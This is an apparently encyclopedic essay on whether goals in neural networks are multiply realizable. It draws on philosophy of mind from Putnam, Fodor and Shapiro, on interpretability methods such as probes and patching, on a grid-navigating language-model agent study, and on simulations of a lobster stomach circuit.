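# Multiple realizability of goals in neural networks

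## What a goal is and what a mechanism is in a neural network

A goal is multiply realizable if different internal mechanisms can implement it. The term comes from the philosophy of mind, where Hilary Putnam argued in the 1960s that pain can't be one particular kind of brain state, because creatures with quite different brains can all feel it. If one goal can have many mechanisms in artificial neural networks, someone who has found it in one network may not know what to look for in another. Conversely, if one mechanism can serve different goals, recognising a familiar mechanism in a network doesn't show what the network will use it for.

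A household thermostat illustrates the difference between a goal and a mechanism. Some thermostats contain a strip of two metals that bends as the room cools and closes a switch. Others have a digital sensor and a chip whose comparator checks the reading against a stored number. Either kind can hold a room at 20 degrees, so the same goal can have different mechanisms. Turning the dial on the digital model to 18 or 25 changes the temperature at which the room settles, but the comparator works as it did before. An engineer therefore couldn't determine the target temperature by examining the comparator alone.

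The computer scientist McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, ascribed three beliefs to a simple thermostat (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. McCarthy granted that this is of modest use for any single thermostat, but across the class of possible thermostats, the ascribed beliefs stay more constant than the mechanisms that measure the temperature. The philosopher Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, made the converse point that the same control mechanism, attached to other inputs and outputs, will regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train.

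A goal is a condition that a system brings about, and adjusts its behaviour to bring about, across a range of circumstances. A mechanism is the parts of a system and their causal organization that together produce a behaviour. The particular mechanism that carries a goal in a given system is the goal's realizer. The range of circumstances is an important part of the definition of a goal. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, imagines an animal that waves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One stimulus and one movement cover everything it does, so saying that it wants food adds nothing. Saying this is useful when an animal gets food in many ways, after many different sensory triggers, and only the food unites them. Bennett rules out the thermostat by that test. The definition above is looser and barely includes it,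 as a very poor case, because the thermostat corrects for both frost and open windows but does so in response to a single temperature reading.

### How a network computes

An artificial neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. Its units sit in layers. Each unit takes the numbers coming from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and puts the sum through a simple fixed function, for instance one that turns every negative sum into zero. In symbols,

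$$a_j = f\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i + b_j\Big)$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of unit $j$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight on the connection from unit $i$, and $b_j$ is a constant. Training sets the weights and constants by nudging them, over a great many examples, towards a better score. After that they normally stay put, while the activations change with every input. In a language model the input is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), every token has its own set of activations at every layer, and the output is a probability for each possible next token. Nobody writes the method of calculation in. Whatever method there is, training has left it in the weights.

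A single unit often matches no concept that people have a word for, so researchers look for patterns across many units. A direction is a pattern that gives each unit's activation a fixed weight, which can be positive, negative or zero. Its strength on a given input is a single number, which may track a property of the input, such as whether the text is in French. A feature is a property that a network represents. A circuit is a subset of the units and connections that performs a given computation. A function is localized if a few identifiable parts perform it, and distributed if it depends on a pattern across many parts that also serve other functions. For example, some networks store all their items in the same set of weights. A function is redundant if the network implements it more than once.

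### What probes and interventions establish

Researchers have four main tools for connecting these inner parts with behaviour. One is a probe, a simple model trained to predict some property from a network's activations. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes the information a state carries, which is what it correlates with upstream, from its use, which is what it brings about downstream. A probe measures information. Chalmers's example is a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play the board game Othello. Using probes, they could tell from the activations which squares held black or white tiles. That alone left open whether the network used the information to choose its moves, since many things correlate with a board position. So Li and colleagues changed the activations, replacing the pattern for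 a black tile on one square with the pattern for a white one, and the network's moves changed to suit the altered board.

Patching replaces some activations with those from another input or model and records the effect on behaviour. In the best-known case, which Chalmers recounts, Kevin Meng and colleagues studied a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They corrupted the activations for the tower's name so that the model no longer produced "Paris", then restored the original activations place by place to see which ones brought the answer back. Certain activations in a middle layer had the largest effect, apart from those just before the output. When the researchers retrained that layer to favour "Rome", the model also produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when a prompt began with Rome and called for the name of its tower, the model did not produce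 "The Eiffel Tower". Patching had found a place that affected answers to one kind of question, which does not show that the fact itself was stored there.

Steering adds a direction to the activations to change behaviour. If it works, the direction can influence the behaviour, though a strong enough push may act along a route that the network never uses without steering. Ablation removes a part or a direction to see what depends on it. If the behaviour collapses, the missing part was necessary under the conditions of the test, but a part can be necessary without being specific to that behaviour. If nothing happens, the part may have been idle, or a second copy may have taken over. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, compare the situation with neuroscience, where recordings first suggest what a group of cells does and interventions then test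 it. They add that complex behaviours in language models often come from distributed algorithms with many parts. A single ablation is therefore unlikely to settle how such a behaviour is produced.

### Four things that "the goal" may mean

A researcher who reports finding a network's goal might mean at least four things: a representation of the target, an evaluation of outcomes, a plan for reaching the target, or the overall disposition to pursue it. These usually occur together in people but need not in a network, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. Chalmers points out that if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system, it may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition could be something the system takes to be true or merely supposes, rather than something it aims at.

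*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which several of these diverge. The language model GPT-OSS-20B moved through square grids with walls, one step at a time. The prompt contained the grid and an instruction to reach a goal square, and the model wrote out some reasoning before it moved.

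A non-linear probe could roughly read the target from the activations, identifying the contents of the squares with about 70% accuracy. On 11 by 11 grids it reached 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe, so the model does not seem to have encoded the map as a simple set of directions. The probe identified the goal square in 83 to 99% of cases, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal. After the model had reasoned, the probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%.

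By contrast, the agent's short-range plan was easier to decode after the reasoning than before it. A second decoder, which predicted the upcoming moves all at once, got the next move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before the reasoning and 66.5% using those from after it. For sequences of five or more moves, the decoder did better with the activations from before the reasoning, but even then it got all five moves right only 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. A researcher who looked only at activations from after the reasoning would therefore learn more about the next move, but less about where the agent was heading, than one who looked at those from before it.

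The agent's disposition, meaning what it tends to pursue, is different again. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. They conjecture that associations from training, where keys mean progress in a game, compete with the target in the prompt. If so, the prompt names the target but only partly determines what the agent tends to pursue.

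This experiment mostly does not address goals in the sense of evaluation. Evaluation is clearest in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a program scores a system's behaviour. The score, or reward, usually comes from outside the network, which may or may not contain its own estimate of how good an outcome would be.

| Sense of "the goal" | In a thermostat | In the grid agent | Where a network might hold it |
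|---|---|---|---|
| Representation of the target | the dial setting | the location of the goal square | the prompt, then activations |
| Evaluation of outcomes | the gap between reading and setting | how good a square or move is | activations that the weights compute |
| Plan | none | the next several moves | activations, or the written reasoning |
| Disposition | bringing the room to 20 degrees in any weather | reaching the square from any start | weights, together with the prompt |

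The last column follows Chalmers's distinction between active and standing attitudes. Active attitudes would lie in a network's activations, and standing ones, such as a belief about the capital of France that a person keeps while asleep, would lie in its weights. The prompt complicates this for language models, because the weights may hold a general readiness to pursue whatever target the prompt names. In that case, the prompt corresponds to the dial and the weights to the comparator.

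Arghal and colleagues also tried patching. Replacing a single layer's activations at the kind of tokens the probes had read from had no effect on what the agent did. Patching changed its choices only when it covered all layers at once, and only at the tokens that described the grid or at the token just before the move. These tests were preliminary, but they are a reason for caution about all such probe readings, because the probes could read the target at places where patching could not change it.

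### An inner state or a pattern in behaviour

A disagreement about what goals are underlies the choice of tools. On the representational view, a goal is an internal state that combines with information about the world to steer what the system does. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) presents a current version of this view, on which goals control rational behaviour and can also be combined with each other. Someone who wants to run a marathon and wants to avoid injury can form the goal of running it uninjured, and will train differently. Behaviours don't combine in this way. Suppose a rat reaches a big cheese by way of a small blue one on one occasion and a small pink one on another. Averaging the two routes might send it straight to the big cheese, past both small ones. To get all three, it has to combine the goals before working out a route, which is a reason to think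 that something inside the rat represents the goal separately from the behaviour.

Abel and Ho separate the form of such a representation from its meaning, so a goal can be multiply realizable even on the representational view. Eating out less and cooking at home more differ in form but are nearly the same in practice. In decision theory, if a function $u$ assigns a number to each outcome, then $\alpha u + \beta$, with $\alpha$ positive, assigns different numbers but ranks every gamble in the same order. However, not every form can express every goal. Abel and Ho restate a theorem that in any finite environment of the standard kind, there is some division of strategies into acceptable and unacceptable ones that no reward can express if it depends only on the latest state.

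On the interpretive view, a goal is a pattern in behaviour that an observer usefully describes. An observer taking what Dennett calls the intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, any system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and extensively this way really has beliefs and desires, and he did not think this made them a matter of taste. Martians who could compute the movement of every particle on Earth might predict each movement of a stockbroker's finger as he orders 500 shares, but they would miss something real if they didn't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order. Dennett considers it a further empirical question whether a matching pattern exists inside the broker's head.

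Dennett also thought that the outer pattern constrains the inner one as systems grow richer. As the thermostat gains the ability to detect shivering people, some information about geography and the job of buying its own fuel, it becomes harder to find anything other than a heating system that it could control. Perhaps one mechanism can easily serve many goals only while it has few links to the world.

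Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude, more sceptically, in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Observing behaviour doesn't settle how specifically to describe a goal, since a mouse that seeks cheese might want this cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Multiple realizability makes it hard to identify the goal from internal mechanisms, because different systems, or even one system, may pursue cheese by different algorithms. Part of the goal may also lie outside the system, as when a mouse finds cheese but represents its target only as something yellow.

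Rajcic and Søgaard support this with a test. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained further classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks do not encode goals directly. The result shows only that one way of reading weights failed, which is too little to support that conclusion. Sorting points into two classes is also a task rather than a condition that a system adjusts its behaviour to bring about. And because the weights determine what a network does with every input, running each network on a few sample points would have shown which task it had learned, unless the two tasks happened to share their solutions.

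Their worry about transfer from one system to another is harder to dismiss, and it applies on either view of goals. To assess whether language models have beliefs and desires, Goldstein and Levinstein look at both internal representations and dispositions to act in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. Defining a goal as a condition that a system brings about across circumstances allows for both, because the definition leaves open whether any single inner state carries the goal.

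### Function, algorithm and implementation

"Different mechanism" is ambiguous because a system can be described at more than one level. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for systems that process information, and Ku and colleagues apply them to language models. The level of function describes what problem the system solves, the level of algorithm describes what representations and steps it uses, and the level of implementation describes what physically carries out those steps. Two thermostats that both switch the heat on a degree below the setting and off a degree above it, one with a metal strip and one with a chip, differ only in implementation. A third thermostat that varies the heat in proportion to the shortfall uses a different algorithm, but all three solve the same problem of keeping the room at 20 degrees.

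Networks that produce the same outputs can differ in implementation or in algorithm. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but leaves every output the same, which is a slight difference in implementation. Two networks might also reach the same outputs by different steps, which is a difference in algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), a study of networks that do arithmetic with remainders, attributes much of the confusion over whether networks learn the same thing to comparisons that mix up levels of analysis. Ku and colleagues point out that the line between algorithm and implementation isn't always clear in a network.

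The grain of a description, meaning how detailed it is, can determine whether two networks count as having the same mechanism before anyone examines them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that every network has a trivial explanation at the level of implementation, which is the complete record of its computation on a given input. At that grain, almost any two networks with different weights have different mechanisms, so almost any goal they share is multiply realized. At the coarsest grain, all networks that heat a room to 20 degrees have the same mechanism, because each is described only as "something that brings the room to 20 degrees". A claim that two networks have the same goal but different mechanisms is informative only at a grain between these extremes, and anyone who makes the claim has to specify that grain.

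## Pain in humans and octopuses: the argument from many realizers

In the 1960s some materialist philosophers held the identity theory, the view that every kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. They meant this as an empirical discovery, like the discovery that temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy, which nobody could make just by thinking about the words. Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, did not object to claims of that form but argued that the identity theory was probably false.

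The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* sets out the argument in two premises and a conclusion:

1. At least some kinds of mental state can have realizers of distinct physical kinds.
2. If a kind of mental state can have realizers of distinct physical kinds, it is not identical to any one of those physical kinds.
3. So at least some kinds of mental state are not identical to any one physical kind.

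The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. Premise 2 is close to a logical truth, since if pain were identical to physical state P, nothing could be in pain without being in P. Most of the dispute has been about premise 1.

To defend the identity theory for pain, someone has to find a physical-chemical state that mammals, reptiles and molluscs can all be in (Putnam had no doubt that octopuses feel pain) but that no physically possible creature without pain could be in. Natural law would also have to guarantee that any extraterrestrial that feels pain is in that state. Putnam thought evolution might conceivably arrive at one physical basis for pain everywhere, since the eyes of octopuses and mammals are nearly the same even though they evolved from different kinds of cells. But the identity theory requires every mental state to have just one physical basis,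 so a single counterexample would refute it. Putnam suggested hunger, which a mammal and an octopus can share, and he thought it overwhelmingly probable that some such state has a different physical basis in the two animals.

Premise 1 is therefore an unproven empirical claim. It requires only that pain could have different physical realizers, so philosophers have supported it with imagined silicon robots and Martians full of green slime as well as with octopuses. Possible cases are enough to refute an identity, but they don't show how often real systems do the same thing by different means.

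Hunger is closer to a goal than pain is. Putnam remarked that people wouldn't count an animal as thirsty unless its behaviour seemed directed toward drinking and it became satiated afterwards. People attribute goals in the same way. A rat and an octopus both look for food when they have gone without it, change route when something blocks them, and stop when they have eaten enough. If the neural mechanisms behind this behaviour differ in kind, the goal of getting food is not identical to either mechanism. Premise 1 is arguably safer here than it is for pain, because a goal defined by what a system brings about doesn't have to feel like anything, whereas someone may insist that a pain must feel painful.

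### Why a list of realizers is not a scientific kind

An identity theorist's obvious reply is that pain is the state of having either the human brain state, the octopus brain state or the Martian equivalent. Putnam dismissed this as ad hoc. Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, gave a reason for dismissing it, as part of a larger argument that sciences such as psychology and economics don't reduce to physics.

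Fodor's argument depends on the difference between types and tokens. The string "1 1 2" contains three tokens (individual numerals) but only two types. Token physicalism is the claim that every event the sciences study is a physical event. Type physicalism is the stronger claim that, roughly, every property mentioned in the laws of any science is a physical property. Suppose one person's hunger this morning is a physical event and an octopus's hunger is another. Token physicalism is then true of both, even if they have no interesting physical property in common.

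Reduction, in the sense that Fodor attacked, requires a match between types. Say that psychology contains a law that states of kind $S_1$ bring about states of kind $S_2$. To reduce it, a scientist needs a physical law and two "bridge laws" that connect the vocabularies:

$$S_1x \leftrightarrow Px, \qquad Px \rightarrow P^*x, \qquad S_2x \leftrightarrow P^*x$$

The psychological law then follows from the physical one. If $S_1$ has many realizers, though, the first bridge becomes a long disjunction, in which $\lor$ means "or":

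$$S_1x \leftrightarrow P_1x \lor P_2x \lor \dots \lor P_nx$$

Fodor's example was Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good. People make monetary exchanges with wampum, dollar bills and cheques. A physicist could in principle describe every exchange that ever happens, but what the exchanges have in common is not physical. A bridge law would also have to cover kinds of money that nobody has invented.

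The disjunction isn't a kind because it doesn't figure in laws. Fodor took it to be a law that sunlight on green plants causes them to make carbohydrate, and another law that friction causes heat. It follows that anything that is either sunlight on a green plant or friction causes either carbohydrate production or heat. This is true, but Fodor denied that it is a law. Experiments on leaves give no reason to expect that rubbing two sticks together will produce heat. A disjunction of brain states has the same defect. Findings about hunger in rats support predictions about hunger in octopuses only if the two states have something in common besides belonging to the disjunction.

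Fodor admitted that this reasoning is circular, because he defined natural kinds by the laws they occur in and had no independent account of what a law is. Someone who accepts disjunctive laws can reject the reasoning, but then needs another account of what makes something a natural kind.

The same picture explains why laws about minds or money have exceptions even though the underlying physics may have none. Hunger generally leads to foraging, but in unusual conditions a particular realizer of hunger may have no lawful connection to any realizer of foraging. The generalization then fails for that animal, and the explanation lies at the lower level. Realizers that behave alike in ordinary conditions can therefore break down differently, as the lobster and crab experiments described below show.

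### From many realizers to functionalism

If hunger is not a physical kind, hungry creatures must have something else in common. Functionalists hold that they share a pattern of causes and effects. On this view, hunger is whatever state tends to result from a lack of food and, together with the animal's other states, tends to cause foraging and eating.

In *What Psychological States are Not*, Block and Fodor (1972) used the premise about many realizers to argue that a theory of mind has to be at least this abstract. They cited Karl Lashley's view that many different brain structures can serve a given psychological function. They conceded that people might dispute how generally this is true, but pointed out that early injury can lead a right-handed person to develop language in the right hemisphere. They also argued that evolution might produce similar psychologies in distantly related animals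 under similar pressures, without similar physiology. Finally, they thought it likely that, for any correlation between mental and physical states in an organism, someone could build a machine with a similar psychology in which the correlation fails.

Putnam's version of functionalism used a machine table, which lists a system's possible states and gives, for each state and input, the probabilities of the next state and of the outputs. A toy table for a foraging animal could have two states. In state A the animal rests, and after six hours without food it goes into state B. In state B it searches, and when it finds food it eats and returns to A. The table doesn't specify what A and B are made of. They could be patterns of firing in neurons or two positions of a switch, and Putnam pointed out that even a body with an immaterial soul could satisfy such a table. Hunger would be state B, or its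 counterpart in a far richer table. The proposal needs restrictions, because Putnam already noted that everything is an automaton of this kind under some description, and he later argued that any physical system implements any automaton.

Block and Fodor thought that functionalism had the right kind of abstraction but that machine tables did not. A machine table identifies each state by its outputs and by the states that follow it. Suppose one person's most likely response to a stubbed toe is "damn" and another's is "darn". On this criterion they are in different states, so they don't have the same kind of pain. This difference spreads to earlier states, because states that lead to different states are themselves different. If there is a path from every state to every other, two automata that differ anywhere have no states in common. By the same reasoning, two robots that both fetch cups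 would have different goals if only one of them beeped on arrival.

Block and Fodor also saw a difficulty with desires. Each state in a machine table is one that the machine can be in at a given moment. A person can be in the middle of speaking French, but they observed that nobody is in the middle of "desiring a lollipop", because wanting one is a standing disposition. They concluded that such a desire may not correspond to any single state in the table, though it could still correspond to an abstract property of how the table is organized. The search for goals in neural networks may face the same difficulty, since a goal might be a property of a network's organization rather than any one pattern of activations.

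Block and Fodor also took it as obvious that one physical state can realize different psychological states at different times, which would create another problem for lists of realizers. Suppose physical state P sometimes realizes hunger and sometimes fear. Then P belongs on both lists, and the theory implies that any animal in P is both hungry and afraid, which contradicts the supposition. The theorist could add times and places to each entry, but Block and Fodor thought this would mean abandoning the search for laws.

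This argument shows at most that the identity theory is too narrow, not that functionalism is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by 1988 Putnam had used the argument against functionalism too, arguing that systems in different computational states can have the same mental state. If so, two systems with the same goal might differ in their algorithms as well as in what they are made of.

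### Many realizers inside one individual

A stronger thesis holds that the same kind of mental state can have different neural realizers within a single animal, not only across species such as rats and octopuses. Ned Block argued in 1978 that if psychologists narrowed their kinds until each matched one neural kind, they would lose nearly all their generalizations. In 1993 Ronald Endicott backed this up with evidence of the brain's plasticity. After injury, during development or when the demands of a task change, different structures in one brain can come to serve a given function. Terence Horgan went further in the same year, writing that, for all anyone knew, a person's mental states might have radically different neural realizers even given the structure of that person's nervous system at a single moment.

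Horgan presented this as an open possibility. Carrie Figdor argued in 2010 that cognitive neuroscientists already take it seriously under the name "degeneracy", meaning that structurally different elements can perform the same function. They adopted the idea largely because brain scans often show different areas active in different people doing the same task, and sometimes in one person doing the task twice.

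Horgan's version applies most directly to an artificial network whose weights no longer change. Such a network might compute the same result in different ways for different inputs, or its weights might implement one function twice. During training, the weights change, so the realizer could also vary over time, as Endicott described for brains.

But not every difference in detail makes for a different realizer. *Multiple Realizability* (Endicott 2005) distinguishes shallow variation from deep variation. Let F be the function and B the set of properties that might realize it. F is variable with respect to B if B contains two properties, G and H, that are each sufficient for F under the laws of nature, and F can occur with either one without the other. The variation is deep if B also contains no property K that, under those laws, is present exactly when F is.

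Temperature in an ideal gas has only the shallow kind. Two samples at the same temperature have molecules in different places moving in different directions, but both have the same mean kinetic energy, which is the K. A single sample also passes through many molecular arrangements while its temperature stays the same. The philosopher John Bickle used this to argue that variation within an individual over time does not prevent reduction, since temperature is a textbook case of reduction. Two networks might similarly differ in most of their weights but share a K, which comparing the weights one by one would not reveal.

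Plasticity is also weaker evidence for multiple realizability than it seems. People who recover speech or movement after brain damage usually recover imperfectly, and in those cases it isn't clear that the new structure performs the same function as the old one.

### Local reduction and mismatched grains

David Lewis answered Putnam in 1969 with an example about a lottery. Someone says that there is only one winning number, that the winning number is 03, and that the winning number is 61. The statements seem inconsistent until the speaker explains that there is one winning number per week, and that 03 won this week and 61 last week. Likewise, there can be a single physical realizer of pain in human nervous systems and a different one in molluscs. Jaegwon Kim developed this into a theory of local reduction, in which each bridge law holds only for systems with a given type of structure. If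 $T$ is the structure, $M$ the mental state and $P$ the physical state, the law has the form

$$Tx \rightarrow (Mx \leftrightarrow Px)$$

Temperature is another precedent from physics. It is one thing in a gas and something else in a solid or a plasma, and even a vacuum, which contains no molecules, can have a temperature. Physicists and philosophers still regard the reduction of temperature as successful.

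Anti-reductionists reply, as Endicott explains, that psychologists also want generalizations that hold across species, and that realizers vary within a species too. If they vary over time in one person, the structure $T$ has to be narrowed, in the extreme case to one individual at one moment, which leaves the law with little generality.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the reduction. An engineer with a single trained network may need only a local claim, such as that the goal depends on a certain circuit in that network. The claim may not hold after the engineer retrains the network, or for a different network. If the network uses different circuits for the same goal on different inputs, the claim is wrong even for that one network.

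In 1999, William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected to premise 1. They said that its defenders describe minds so coarsely that anything that seeks food counts as hungry, but describe brains so finely that every small anatomical difference makes a new kind of brain state. When the two descriptions are equally detailed, they argued, mental and neural kinds correspond across species. Neuroscientists can learn about human vision by studying macaques only because the mechanisms have a good deal in common. Mark Couch made a similar point about the octopus eye, which Putnam had thought virtually identical to a mammal's. Octopus and primate eyes have different pigments, retinas and ways of focusing. They also respond to different light and have different reaction times, so a more detailed description shows that their functions differ as well as their mechanisms.

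Ken Aizawa replied that Bechtel and Mundale misdescribed how brain mapping works, and that multiple realization had never ruled out comparing the brains of different species. His stronger reply appealed to what he called compensatory differences, where a change in one component makes up for a change in another. For example, a wire's electrical resistance rises with length and falls with thickness, so a long, thick wire and a short, thin one of the same metal can have exactly the same resistance. Even when the resistance and the wires' dimensions are both described precisely, the same property has several physical bases. The grain objection therefore rules out some supposed cases of multiple realization, perhaps including hunger in rats and octopuses, but it can't rule out all of them.

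### A test for different realizers

In 2000, Lawrence Shapiro used corkscrews to explain what makes two realizers relevantly different. Two corkscrews that differ only in colour are not different realizers, because colour doesn't affect how they pull corks. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one aren't different realizers either, since both metals are rigid enough for the job. But a corkscrew that uses a lever and one that uses a rack and pinion are different realizers, because they remove the cork in different ways.

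Shapiro then posed a dilemma. If two realizers have the same causally relevant properties, they are really one realizer. If they differ in those properties, few interesting laws will be true of both, and the others will be "numbingly dull", such as the law that all mousetraps can catch mice, so it would be pointless to put them in one kind. Rosenberg replied in 2001 that Shapiro had overlooked natural selection, the most important source of multiple realization in nature. Selection favours structures for their effects, so it can preserve different structures that have the same effect, and biologists have much to say about why those structures persist. Training resembles selection in one respect, because a network's score depends on its outputs and not on how it produces them.

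In 2012 Shapiro and Thomas Polger turned these ideas into explicit criteria, which they refined in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). Put in terms of two systems, A and B, they come to this:

1. A and B perform the same function. Matching behaviour in the same circumstances is not enough to establish it.
2. The science that studies mechanisms classifies A's mechanism and B's as different in kind.
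3. The features that make the mechanisms different are among those by which A and B perform the shared function.
4. The mechanisms differ by more than A and B differ in how they perform the function.

The slogan is that the two systems must be "differently the same". Steel and aluminium corkscrews fail the third criterion, while rewired and normal ferrets fail for other reasons. Researchers rerouted the nerve fibres of developing ferrets so that signals from the eyes reached the auditory cortex. These ferrets could see, but less well than normal ferrets, so Polger and Shapiro denied that the two groups had the same visual function. Shapiro also noted that the differences in the brains explained only the differences in vision.

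Polger and Shapiro, in *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond*, conclude that natural cases of multiple realization are relatively uncommon. They add that psychology can be a science in its own right without such cases, so long as it gives its own causal explanations. Mazviita Chirimuuta objects that the fourth criterion would probably exclude many cases of biological robustness, in which a system keeps its function while its parts change, and that a theory of multiple realization ought to capture exactly these cases.

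The test also leaves plenty of room for judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shapiro and Polger denied in 2012 that camera eyes and compound eyes were a genuine case of multiple realization. They argued that the two eyes do the same thing in the same way when described coarsely, and respond to different light when described finely. In their 2016 book, the same comparison meets the criteria.

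### Twenty million versions of a lobster's stomach circuit

The neurons that control a crustacean's stomach make a good test because they are few and biologists have traced their connections. A small cluster of them, the stomatogastric ganglion, produces the pyloric rhythm, which drives muscles involved in digesting food. In each cycle, three groups of neurons fire in turn: the pyloric dilator (PD), lateral pyloric (LP) and pyloric (PY) neurons. Producing this rhythm is a function of the circuit but not by itself a goal, since a circuit could produce the rhythm without adjusting anything to keep it going.

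Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated the circuit with three model cells, one for each phase, connected by seven inhibitory synapses. Each synapse could have one of five or six strengths, from zero to a level that nearly fixed the receiving cell's voltage while the signal lasted. This gave 135,000 combinations of synapse strengths. They also used five versions of the pacemaker cell that starts the cycle, five of LP and six of PY, giving 150 combinations of cells. They ran every set of synapses with every set of cells and sorted the results.

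| Circuits | Number | Share of all circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 20,250,000 | 100% |
| Firing in the right order ("pyloric-like") | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| Matching real lobsters on 15 features ("pyloric") | 452,516 | 2.2% |

The 15 features included the length of the cycle, the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. A circuit counted as pyloric only if every feature lay within two standard deviations of the average in recordings from 99 lobsters. All 150 combinations of cells could meet this standard with some choice of synapses. In the pyloric circuits, six of the seven synapses ranged over every strength tested. The seventh, from LP to PY, was stronger than the second-lowest nonzero setting in only 0.1% of these circuits, and it is also weak in the real animal.

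Prinz and colleagues then tightened the standard. They picked a fast, a medium and a slow rhythm and looked for circuits that came within 10% of each one on all 15 features. They found 534 circuits for the fast rhythm, 633 for the medium and 207 for the slow, and most synapses still varied over the full range. But almost 98% of the simulated circuits failed to match real lobsters at all, and circuits with identical synapses could produce quite different rhythms if their cells differed. Many combinations work, but whether one value works depends on the others making up for it, which is Aizawa's compensation at the scale of a circuit.

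These circuits do well on most of Shapiro and Polger's criteria. Their functions match to within about 10%, while individual synapses differ in strength by a factor of ten or more, and the synapses help produce each circuit's rhythm. It is harder to settle whether the circuits differ in kind, as the second criterion requires. They all come from one wiring diagram and use the same kinds of ion channel, so a critic could call them a single mechanism with different settings. But some pyloric circuits had synapses of zero strength, which amounts to a different wiring diagram. The number of realizers also depends on the level of description. There are thousands if we distinguish circuits by their synapses, but perhaps only one if we describe them all as a pacemaker inhibiting two followers, which rebound one after the other. That single realizer would be Endicott's K.

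A simulation can show only that a function is multiply realizable. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether real circuits are built this way and whether a database of models can settle the matter. The model also merged several neurons into one cell and left out two cell types. Prinz and colleagues acknowledged that fewer circuits might pass if they also had to respond properly to the chemicals that modulate the rhythm. Measurements from living tissue make the simulation more credible. Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reports that many of the circuit's important parameters vary two- to sixfold in experiments, and infers that each animal produces a good enough rhythm in its own way.

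If that is right, crabs whose rhythms look alike in ordinary conditions should respond differently to stress, and biologists have tested this with heat and acidity. *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?* (Marder, Haddad and colleagues, 2015) reports that as a crab's ganglion warms, the rhythm speeds up while the relative timing of its phases stays the same. At more extreme temperatures, the rhythm breaks down, or "crashes". The rhythm is also robust to changes in acidity. In the experiments described in *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis* (2018), researchers kept dissected ganglia alive in saline and changed its pH every 15 minutes, in steps from 7.8 down to 5.5 or up to 10.4. One ganglion's rhythm kept its three phases until the most acidic step and recovered in normal saline.

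*Alterations in network robustness upon simultaneous temperature and pH perturbations* (2024) combined the two stresses by heating preparations from 11 to about 33 °C in normal, acid or alkaline saline. The rhythm broke down in several different ways. *In vivo effects of temperature on the heart and pyloric rhythms* (2019) notes that individual crabs vary significantly in how they respond to temperature and pH, and that biologists think this comes from differences in the membranes of corresponding neurons. Marder likewise concludes that differences hidden during normal performance show up when the rhythm crashes.

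The explanation is partly an inference, because seeing two circuits crash differently doesn't show what differs between them. Marder and colleagues point out that the environment may also affect the temperature at which a circuit crashes. Some of the variety could therefore come from the water the crabs had lived in, though the water would presumably still have to act by changing something in the circuit.

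Two of these crabs have circuits with the same function at 11 °C but may not at 33 °C, so whether the function is the same depends on the conditions included. The same is true of a goal, since two systems can agree over a narrow range of circumstances but not over a wider one. Agreement on ordinary inputs is weak evidence that two systems have the same mechanism, and testing them on unusual inputs is one way to find out whether they do.

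### Why mechanisms still matter

Some philosophers have taken the argument from many realizers as a reason to ignore mechanisms. They reason that if hunger can be realized in neurons or silicon, we can understand it without studying neurons. Putnam encouraged this view with the example of a cubical peg with sides of 15/16 of an inch, which fits through a square hole one inch wide but not through a round hole one inch across. Putnam held that the shapes and sizes explain this and the positions of the molecules don't, because the result would be the same if the same shapes were made of different molecules.

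Sober (1999) answered in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* that an explanation with more detail than Putnam wanted is still an explanation. Scientists explain why smoking causes cancer by finding out which ingredients of the smoke are carcinogenic. Different cigarettes might contain different carcinogens, but the chemistry would still be relevant to why people get cancer.

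McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, trace the mistake to two meanings of "autonomy". Psychology has ontological autonomy if its kinds are not identical to kinds of brain state, and McGrath and Russin accept that multiple realizability supports this. It has methodological autonomy if researchers can and must study the mind independently of whatever implements it. They argue that ontological autonomy doesn't imply methodological autonomy, because whether a mechanism helps someone work out a function depends on whether people can interpret that mechanism, regardless of how many other mechanisms could have performed the same function.

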